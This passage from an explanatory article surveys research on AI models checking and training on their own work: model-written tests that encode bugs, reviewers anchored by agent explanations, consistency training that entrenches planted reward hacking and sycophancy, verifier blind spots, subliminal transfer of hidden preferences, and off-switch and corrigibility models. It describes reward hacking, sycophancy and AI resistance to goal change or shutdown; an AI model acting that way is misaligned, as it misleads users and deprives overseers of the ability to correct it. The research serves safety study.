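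These were moral judgments about images, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. The reviewers also hadn't written the explanations themselves. A model that reviews its own explanation may do worse, because whatever led it to leave out a step could also keep it from checking for missing steps.

### Tests written by models for code written by models

Software tests can separate these two kinds of failure because each test pairs an input with an expected answer. If the writer never thinks of the relevant case, no test will include an input that reveals the fault. If the writer misunderstands what the program should do, a test may have the right input but the wrong expected answer.

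Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately how well tests trigger faults and how well they detect them. In their terms, a set of tests triggers a fault if at least one input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault if a test also reports that behaviour as wrong.

Hamidi and colleagues collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models. Almost any test would have revealed 43,272 of the faults, so they set those aside and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, which left 6,066. Sets of model-written tests triggered between 32% and 39% of these faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1% to 2%. More than nine in ten of the triggered faults went undetected, mainly because the tests' expected answers were wrong.

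The models that wrote the tests had seen the faulty code, which probably misled them. When models wrote the expected answers from the task description instead, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. Konstantinou and colleagues had found a larger difference between tests written with and without seeing the code, but asking models to reason step by step didn't reduce the harm from seeing it.

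*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* shows how much the code a model sees affects the tests it writes. The researchers took 318 faulty pieces of code from open-source Java projects, each with a repaired version, asked 11 models to write tests, and ran every test on both versions. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the repaired one. Those tests missed the fault because they didn't exercise it.

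The remaining tests that passed on the faulty version failed on the repaired one, so they were checking for faulty behavior. One fault made a comparison function treat two identical pieces of text as different if the program stored them in different formats. A model given this code wrote a test that passed only if the function returned the wrong result.

The table gives the average share of all tests that required a fault or exposed one. The last column gives the proportion of tests in these two groups that required the fault, calculated from the average number in each group.

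| What the model saw | Tests requiring the fault | Tests exposing the fault | Proportion requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% | 57% |
| Faulty code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% | 55% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% | 38% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% | 40% |
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% | 5% |

The model wrote the description itself, after reading the faulty code. Its instructions were to describe what the code was meant to do, and they included a warning that the code might be wrong. A function's name and the surrounding code often make its purpose clear, so the model could describe the correct behaviour even though the code did something else. In the example above, the test based on the description checked for the right result and exposed the fault.

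This fix, which a model makes for itself, works reasonably well. Models that saw only the description exposed faults in an average of 73 of the 318 pieces of code, compared with 45 for models that saw only the code. Hiding the code seems to stop the model from following the faulty behaviour, since the proportion of tests that require the fault is about the same whether the model sees only the description or neither the description nor the code. The description then directs the model's attention to the right cases, so more tests expose the fault. But the description hardly helps if the model can also see the faulty code.

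Extended reasoning didn't help the models that saw faulty code. With reasoning turned on, the share of tests that required a fault rose from 3.55% to 4.14% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 3.22% to 3.92% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's share of tests that exposed a fault also fell, from 3.96% to 2.50%. Models that were better at exposing faults when they saw the repaired code also tended to write more tests that required the fault when they saw the faulty code (correlation 0.72). A model that understands code better can describe more accurately what the code does, which is a disadvantage if the code is wrong.

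The study can't show how much better people would have been. The researchers kept only faults that at least one human-written test exposes, so human tests catch all of them by construction. People also wrote the faulty code, so the results show that seeing the code misleads a test writer, but not that a model repeats its own misconception when it writes a test.

In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to misread "at most *n*" as "less than *n*". The model then wrote counting tasks and programs to solve them, and the programs' outputs became the answer key. In the first round, the key followed the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. They note that this is close to inevitable, because running a program shows what it does, not what it should do.

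The original model, before anyone had planted the misreading, also produced a second key for the same tasks. This key gave the correct count on 88% to 94% of the tasks, and its program crashed on the rest. After three rounds of training on answers that matched the second key, the model with the misreading answered between 23% and 58% of test questions correctly. When it trained with its own key, it never answered more than 3% correctly.

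Training on the model's own key still removed some errors. In two runs with a weaker planted misreading, it reduced unrelated wrong answers from 20% to 14% in one run and 9% in the other, but answers that followed the misreading rose from 75% to 83% and 88%. In two runs with a stronger misreading, answers that followed it fell from about 92% to 81%, but other wrong answers replaced them. The second key came from a model that the researchers knew was free of the misreading, so its results are a best case.

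### The cases a model doesn't think to test

In the same experiment, only 4 of the 10,924 tasks the model wrote used a list that did not contain the limit, such as counting the numbers that are at most 7 in 3, 6, 9. Both readings of "at most" give the same answer on such lists, so the model originally got them right. After training on the second key, it began to count the nearest number above the limit, as if 9 were at most 7, and gave too high a count in 18% to 38% of its answers on these lists. A test containing only cases where the old misreading gave a wrong answer would have missed the new error.

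Chauhan and colleagues then explicitly asked the model for the missing cases. It wrote none in 2,061 tasks they could check, whereas the original model, without the planted misreading, wrote them in 27% of its tasks. Both models sometimes changed the specification instead, for example by adding that "the cap itself does not count". A second program that followed the changed specification would reproduce the misreading, so an independent answer key would no longer help.

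Part of this result is artificial, because every example the researchers used to plant the misreading had the limit in the list, which trained the model to write that kind of task. The original model's 27% suggests that a model without the misreading also has trouble with the request, but far less.

Programmers have automated ways to look for cases they haven't considered. Coverage tools report which lines or branches a set of tests has run. Mutation testing makes small random changes to the program and counts how many the tests detect. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) points out that coverage doesn't show whether a test checked anything, and that models asked to test their own code tend to follow the ordinary path and check little. The researchers show the model the changes its tests missed, which gives it a list of specific omissions, and ask it to write new tests.

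However, this can only direct attention to the faults on the list. In the study by Hamidi and colleagues, the selected tests covered as much of the program, or detected as many artificial changes, as the full collection did, but triggered fewer than four in ten hard faults. Tests chosen for detecting these changes did about as well as tests chosen for coverage. Earlier work had matched such changes to human errors, but the researchers suggest that language models make different mistakes.

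### Reviewers who read the agent's explanation first

Companies usually require a person to approve an agent's code before adding it to their software. The person has different knowledge and habits from the model, so this should be a more independent check than the model reviewing its own work. But agents explain their work, and the explanation can lead the reviewer to examine the code from the agent's point of view.

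In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) call this problem "rationale-anchored review". They used public documents to model how a typical AI company might use coding agents internally. They then applied safety methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, including one that traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others, even when nothing has broken.

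In Carlucci and colleagues' account, the agent writes a code change and an explanation of it. A developer submits both, and the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, without asking whether the intention was right. In the payment example, the agent might explain that each key belongs to one login session, and a reviewer with that explanation in mind will find that the code implements it correctly. Carlucci and colleagues argue that giving reviewers more time wouldn't solve this, because even a careful reviewer has read the same explanation.

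An automated monitor could provide a second opinion, but the reviewer may already have approved the code by the time the monitor flags a problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that OpenAI uses a language model to monitor almost all of its internal coding agents' activity, with results arriving about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

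Carlucci and colleagues didn't measure how often explanations mislead reviewers, but an experiment by Park and colleagues provides some related evidence because it also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported an error in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% of those with the original wording, and 40.5% of those that sounded confident. Tone had little effect on how much people trusted the model. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.12 when people missed an error, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound explanations, and 1.99 when they noticed one.

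So the way a model presents its reasoning can make a reader less likely to find the error in it. But the participants were members of the public reading a few sentences about a moral question. Programmers may be less easily swayed because they can run the code. A direct test would give two groups of programmers the same faulty code, but give only one group the agent's explanation, and compare how many faults each group found.

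### Blind spots that settle into a codebase

The same misreading can spread from one task to the next. Before an agent changes a program, it reads the existing code, tests and documentation to find out how the program should behave. Its work then becomes part of what the next agent reads. Carlucci and colleagues call the result "codebase saturation". Over months, the tests and documents increasingly reflect the agents' judgments, and any consistent bias in those judgments becomes part of the standard reviewers use to decide what is normal.

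Suppose the company accepts the faulty payment code and its test. Six months later, another agent adds refunds. It infers from the test that keys belong to login sessions, and writes the refund code and more tests on that basis. Eventually a programmer notices the mistake and ties the keys to customers. The corrected program fails the old tests, so the repair looks like a fault. Someone has to recognise that the tests are wrong before the company can accept it.

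Shorter experiments make this plausible. In the *FeatureArc* study, agents that built on their own earlier code almost never noticed an error from a previous stage, and other researchers have found agents copying expected results from the code under test. But none of these studies followed a company's software for months. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions of how companies say they operate, and only the companies have the records that would confirm the pattern. Carlucci's team also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns and warns that this may have skewed which ones they considered.

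A company could look for saturation in its own software by sampling features that agents have maintained for some time and having people who haven't seen the code write new tests from the original requirements. If the new tests failed where the old ones passed, the company would have to work out which were wrong. It could then count the old tests that had preserved an agent's mistake.

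## Training a model on its own judgments

Training a model on its own judgments changes its weights, whereas a self-review changes only one answer. A mistaken judgment used in training can therefore affect everything the model does afterwards, including how it judges its answers in the next round of training. Developers still have good reason to train models this way, because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can label, criticise or score thousands of answers overnight.

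The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. People write a list of principles, the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. The model also compares pairs of answers and picks the better one, and the developers train a reward model on its choices. In self-rewarding, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model scores its own answers and learns to prefer the ones it scored highest.

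Soon after Anthropic published Constitutional AI, one critic warned that training a model on its own feedback could amplify its existing alignment failures, but granted that experiments so far had found more benefit than harm. In Anthropic's experiments, the model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the rewritten answers were generally more harmless than the originals. Large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first, so the criticism may not have mattered much.

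The model that misread "at most" kept most of its misreading when it trained on its own answer key. But this result comes from one small model with one planted flaw, and other flaws may respond differently.

### Consistency training

Africa and Mani (2026) ran a much broader test in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at the same question, so nobody has to supply the right answers.

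The two researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, built 108 model organisms, each with one of four flaws, out of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Some had learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. A third group relied on a spurious correlation and rated restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance. The last group was sycophantic and confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

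After planting a flaw, Africa and Mani had the model produce labels for prompts it had not trained on, trained it on those labels, and measured the flaw again. Five of the seven methods worked this way:

- The model answered three times and kept the answer to which it had given the highest probability.
- A separate ranking model chose among answers that the model had generated in different ways.
- The model answered in several formats, and the researchers kept its standard answer only if at least one other format agreed.
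- The model wrote a draft and then improved it.
- The model scored its answer from 0 to 5 and trained on the answer with the score attached.

The last of these is a simplified form of self-rewarding, since the model trains on its answers however low they score.

The other two methods teach a model to ignore a misleading cue. For example, a user might write that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14 and ask whether that's right. Training pushes the model towards what it produces when a user asks for the divisor, which is 7, without suggesting an answer. One method matches the model's outputs in the two cases, and the other matches its activations.

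The table shows how often each flaw occurred before consistency training, the share of all runs in which it became less common, and the average change in percentage points.

| Flaw | Rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five labelling methods | Change, matching activations | Change, matching outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
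| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Training a model on its own judgments usually reduced two of the flaws but usually made sycophancy worse. The results varied so much between runs that the standard deviations were often larger than the averages.

The two matching columns show large reductions in reward hacking, but those models did barely better than guessing on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. They averaged 28% after matching activations and 26% after matching outputs, compared with about 52% after the labelling methods. Reward hacking takes some skill, so part of its reduction may reflect damage to the model.

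Fixing one flaw could also worsen another. Africa and Mani tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests, and the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

Africa and Mani explain the difference between flaws by proposing that consistency training strengthens whatever a model does reliably. The sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise, so their answers agreed with each other. The reward-hacking models were erratic, with some repeating the same question to inflate a count and others trying to guess the test cases. When Africa and Mani compared the labels that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts, the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

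Earlier researchers had found that the two matching methods reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that those researchers started with ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani applied the same methods to models that were already so sycophantic that even their answers to neutral prompts, meant as good examples, were often sycophantic. The methods can only spread the behaviour that a model shows on neutral prompts.

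Ordinary safety training beforehand seems to limit increases in sycophancy. On average, the labelling methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but changed it by only −0.2 points in the version that developers had already trained with human feedback.

The method's effect also depends on model size, though the evidence is thin. In ten runs on models with 70 billion weights, emergent misalignment fell every time, by 22.2 points on average, but reward hacking rose every time, by 23.0 points on average. Larger models may carry out exploits more coherently, which would make them more consistent. A developer who tested the method on a small model first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reward hacking.

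### Choosing the best-scored answer

Many training methods generate *k* answers to a prompt, score each one, and keep the highest-scoring answer. Africa and Mani proved a proposition about when this selection makes a flaw more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is misaligned, and assume the *k* answers are independent draws from the same model.

If η(s) never falls as *s* rises, the highest-scoring answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as a random answer, and increasing *k* never lowers that likelihood. If η(s) never rises, the opposite holds.

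Suppose 30% of a model's answers are misaligned and these always score highest. The highest-scoring of three answers is aligned only if all three are, which has probability 0.7³ = 34.3%. The other 65.7% of the new labels are misaligned, more than double the original share. With the best of eight, 94% would be misaligned. If misaligned answers always score lowest, one is chosen from three only when all three are misaligned, which has probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. If the score is unrelated to misalignment, the share stays at 30%.

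The proof uses the fact that the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If S is the score of one answer, then

P(highest of k ≤ t) = P(S ≤ t)ᵏ ≤ P(S ≤ t)

Selection therefore shifts the labels towards higher scores, and whether that is good or bad depends on how misaligned the high-scoring answers are.

A developer can estimate η before training by scoring a sample of answers and checking which are misaligned. When Africa and Mani did this, η was nearly flat in most cases. In one of them, the misalignment rate varied between 47% and 56% depending on the score. If it had risen steadily over that range, a random answer would have been misaligned 51.5% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers ranks three-quarters of the way up on average, so it would have been misaligned about 53.8% of the time. Selection could therefore have changed the misalignment rate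 by only about two points, far too little to explain most of the large changes in behaviour.

To find out what explained the improvements, Africa and Mani removed selection. For each prompt, the model generated one answer by always choosing its most likely next word, and was then trained on that answer. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, close to the 9.1-point average for the five labelling methods. Emergent misalignment fell by 0.8 points, compared with an average of 1.8 for the five methods. Most of the reduction in reward hacking therefore seems to come from training on self-generated labels, however the developer chooses them.

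Africa and Mani think the labels differ in content and style from the model's usual output, and that training on them shifts its behaviour. Another possibility is that almost any further training partly overwrites a recently planted flaw. In that case, a flaw from the model's original training might be harder to remove than these results suggest.

Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points without selection, while the five labelling methods raised it by about four points on average, so selecting or refining answers probably contributes to the increase. The comparison isn't very strong, because it rests on 20 runs per flaw and most of the selection methods also generated their answers more randomly.

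Using a different model's scores didn't solve the problem. In a further experiment, a separately trained reward model chose among the flawed model's answers, and sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average. The reward model could choose only from answers the sycophantic model had written, so it had no good option if they all agreed with the user.

Africa and Mani replaced up to half of a reward-hacking model's labels with another model's. This made the training more effective when the new labels came from an unaltered Llama of the same size, but less effective when they came from a much larger Llama. They offer several explanations, including that the larger model's labels were too unlike the smaller model's own, but didn't test which is right.

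### The blind-spot floor

Developers can also train a model only on the errors that a verifier catches. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), by the team behind the "at most" experiment, studies this in a common money-saving arrangement. A cheap model, the student, answers every question, and a stronger model, the verifier, checks the answers. When the verifier rejects an answer, a strong model writes a replacement. The student can then train on the replacements, which should improve it and reduce rejections.

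Suppose the student errs on 10% of questions and the verifier misses 40% of errors. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. The verifier rejects 60 of them, and training on the corrections can gradually eliminate errors of that kind. It accepts the other 40, so nothing in the training data indicates that they are wrong, and progress stalls at an error rate of about 4%. In symbols, the final error rate is roughly

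ε∞ ≈ q₀β₀

where q₀ is the student's initial error rate and β₀ is the verifier's initial conditional miss rate.

Training removes exactly the errors that the verifier can catch, which were 60% of the original total. The student then makes fewer errors, but just as many get past the verifier. By the end, the verifier misses all 40 remaining errors, so its conditional miss rate has risen from 40% to 100%. Apart from false alarms, it no longer rejects any answers, and a developer who relied on it would conclude that the student had become perfect.

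Rajput and colleagues call the floor a conjecture. It assumes that practice on the detected errors doesn't help the student correct the undetected ones. A student might improve generally and correct some of those too, which would lower the floor. If the student also trains on the answers that the verifier accepted, it learns the 40 wrong answers as if they were right, which would raise the floor.

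Rajput and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with a simple classifier that sorted inputs into ten categories. The student started with an error rate of 43.8% and the verifier missed 76.4% of errors, so the predicted floor was 33%. The rate of errors reaching users levelled off at 25%, or at 30% when the student also trained on accepted answers. With a perfect verifier, no errors reached users. The floor rose with the verifier's miss rate. They acknowledge that a floor was close to inevitable because the simulation kept the blind-spot cases out of the training data.

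In the same simulation, using four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered the floor from 25% to 14% but required four times as much checking. Looking up the right answer for a random 40% of cases instead lowered it only to 22%, because the verifier could already judge most of those cases.

No floor could be measured with real language models, because the training made the student worse. In one run, a Qwen model with seven billion weights answered school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini checked the answers. Over several rounds, the true share of wrong answers reaching users ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. The student got worse with every teacher tried, apparently because it trained only on the hardest cases, in a style unlike its own. The conjecture therefore remains untested on the kind of system it is meant to describe.

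The miss rates didn't depend on any training. The same verifier, GPT-4o-mini, missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those made by one with 14 billion weights. Rajput and colleagues think the more capable students made subtler mistakes. A verifier can therefore have a large blind spot without inheriting it from the student. On harder problems, a stronger verifier missed only 5% of errors, but it rejected 46% of answers although only 39% were wrong, which used up much of the saving.

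### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that deleting every training answer that shows a flaw may not stop a model from learning it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers, then trained a student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it tended to say owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

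The effect matters when developers try to repair a model. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its model, goes back to a version from before the flaw appeared, and retrains it on the flawed model's best answers. Those answers may bring the flaw back even if they show no sign of it. Automated researchers that train a target model on its own outputs run a similar risk.

A toy model shows how training on numbers could pass a preference from a teacher to a student. The model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a*. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights to 1, so its liking for owls becomes 2 and it writes 1 instead of 0. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to write 1. This raises *a* to 1, so the student's liking for owls also rises to 1, half the teacher's level, even though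 its training included nothing about owls. If the student's liking for owls depended only on other weights, learning to write 1 would not change it.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for models that share starting weights. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. For any input *x*, let J(x) be the matrix that records how much the model's output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The dot product of that change with Δ is a positive multiple of

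‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this depends on the shared start, because two models with the same weights have the same J. With different starting weights, the student would have its own matrix, and the product could be negative. Even with a shared start, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait, because the movement towards the teacher may be small or may affect other behaviour.

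### Disputed replications

Later researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Most of them trained students with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many directions that addition can use. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student said "wolf" 50.4% of the time under the same instructions as in training, but 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

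In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion about LoRA. When they adjusted the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, separately for every rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also increased transfer, even though developers use them to limit the side effects of training.

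Feng and colleagues also found that more distinct examples strengthen the effect, and that training all the weights needs far more data than low-rank training. These findings may explain why Africa and Mani could not induce the effect reliably, since they describe a training set of 50 examples, whereas Nief and colleagues used 10,000. Africa and Mani had planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth flaw, but dropped it after fewer than 20% of 25 runs passed on a measurable preference.

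Transfer between model families is weak at best. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports none between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered unrelated questions. A student from the same original model counted letters better after training on those answers, though it stayed far behind the teacher. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student. It could learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

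A shared start still isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used families of small models that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. It compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students.

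| Teacher and student | Beat every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These models have between 160 million and about a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. At these sizes, a different starting point makes transfer much weaker and rarer but does not rule it out.

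Researchers also disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal, which suggests that their arrangement matters. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that preserved only each number's frequency. In the Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, but in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. A filter that worked on one model family might fail on another.

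A teacher model can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. Tang and colleagues had the student model write ordinary prose and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. They removed passages that mentioned the preferred animal, but the student still picked up the preference. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely words at each point, leaving animal names out of the comparison greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

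A biased model can pass on its bias just by choosing the training data. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. It measures how much an instruction such as "you love owls" increases a model's preference for the first answer over the second, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. Student models trained on those pairs can acquire the bias, although the biased model wrote none of the answers. Because the method deliberately searches for such pairs, a developer who merely lets a biased model pick training data would probably see a weaker effect.

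## When the standard used to judge a fix is itself wrong

Flawed goals are harder to expose than false beliefs. If a model misreads "at most" and gives wrong counts, anyone can prove the error by recounting the items. An observation can contradict a belief because a belief is a claim about the world, but it can't contradict a goal, which determines the outcomes a system prefers.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to solve its customers' problems, but training leaves the agent with the goal of closing as many support tickets as possible. The agent also believes that customers are happy when it closes their tickets. Complaints can correct that belief, but they won't change the goal, which never depended on anyone being happy. If the developers then propose the goal of solving problems, under which the agent would close 60 tickets a day instead of 100, the change looks like damage by the agent's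 own measure. (A wrong benchmark causes similar trouble for AI agents that search for fixes and keep whatever scores best.)

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, makes the point with a familiar thought experiment, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to produce paperclips. If something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. In symbols, an agent with goal u switches to a new goal u′ only if

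E[u | pursue u′] > E[u | pursue u]

An agent that pursues a goal u already chooses the actions it expects to score best on u, so it normally can't expect to score higher on u by changing its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to change its goal. Giving in might then lead to more paperclips than refusing.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent of this kind will not choose to modify its goal if it accepts only changes that are strict improvements by its present standard. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects and judges the future by its current goal. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have then could adopt a goal that is always satisfied. So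 designers can't solve the problem by making the agent indifferent to its present goal, since it might then stop doing anything useful.

These results concern idealised agents that maximise a single goal. Developers don't need a language model's approval to retrain it, so its goals need not block a repair. The problem arises when the model influences the repair, for example by choosing the training data, judging the result or designing its successor.

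### What an AI would count as a flaw

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that an AI "will fix what it sees as flaws". These may not include the bad goals that people often hope a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice and correct. Today's AIs can't redesign themselves at will, but the page argues that more capable ones eventually could, and would probably want to, since becoming smarter helps with almost any goal. They would choose the changes according to the preferences they already had.

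The page compares such an AI to a serial killer, who would become more dangerous, not kinder, if he became more intelligent and disciplined. Some people do grow kinder as they learn more, but they start with human motives, which often include a wish for harmony as well as revenge. An AI might have to settle conflicts between drives that have no human counterpart, and it would use its other strange drives to do so. If it doesn't care about human welfare, it probably has no wish to start caring.

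Self-repair could remove something good. An AI with a drive like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of the value of new information.

This is a good argument against expecting intelligence alone to fix a bad goal. It doesn't establish that AIs will start out with bad goals, and an AI that mostly wanted what people want would have the same reason to preserve its goals. It also doesn't show that an AI would resist people who tried to change it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises a common argument for such resistance, that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Even if staying on helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with all of them taken together. For instance, the ticket-closing agent might also want to obey its operators.

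### The off-switch game

One way around the problem is to turn the goal into a question of fact. Developers could build an AI to do whatever a person wants while leaving it uncertain about what that is. A mistake about the person's wishes would then be a false belief, which the person could correct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this uncertainty gives a robot a reason to let a human switch it off.

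The robot in their game has three options. It can act at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can propose the act and let the human decide whether to allow it or press the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Let U be the act's value to the human and π(U) the probability that she allows an act of that value. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to an act being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −10. The expected value of acting at once is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the human knows the act's true worth and stops it only when it is bad, the expected value of deferring is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Deferring is better by Δ = 1, so the robot defers.

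Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human than by acting without asking or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, because the human's decision shows the robot which it is. If the human pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

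Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human always stops the bad act but also wrongly stops the good one 5% of the time.

| Chance of the bad case, according to the robot | Human's mistakes | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | Stops 5% of good acts | 8 | 8.55 |
| 0% | Stops 5% of good acts | 10 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the robot's prior (its belief before it sees any evidence) excludes the bad case, so it expects the human only to get in the way and stops deferring. If the true chance of harm is still 10%, acting at once is worth 8 on average, less than the 8.55 that deferring would have been worth.

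Seeing the human reach for the switch doesn't change this robot's estimate, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the strength of the evidence, and this robot's prior for the bad case is 0%. A robot with the correct prior should raise its probability of the bad case from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. The robot that starts at 0% will interpret every attempt to stop it as one of the human's mistakes.

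Moderate overconfidence has the same effect on the decision. If *p* is the robot's probability for the bad case, acting is worth 10 − 20p and deferring is worth 9.5(1 − p), so the robot stops deferring once *p* falls below about 4.8%. A robot that underestimates the risk by half would still defer, but only narrowly.

Sometimes a robot should override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a car that is wrongly confident in its driving would withhold the switch from a competent adult for the same reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the calculation of whether a robot should allow itself to be switched off to cover arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, but the robot still decides based on its own beliefs.

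Designers can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend representing uncertainty accurately, and leave for future work what happens when the robot's model is wrong.

### A sign error that disables the switch

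Carey (2017) took up that question in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve a human whose goals it must infer. Soares and colleagues define a system as corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

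In Carey's game, the robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a gamble. Depending on the human's preferences, the gamble is worth either 2 or −50 to her, with equal probability. She knows her preferences and recommends an option, and a working robot infers her preferences from her recommendation. But in 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54.

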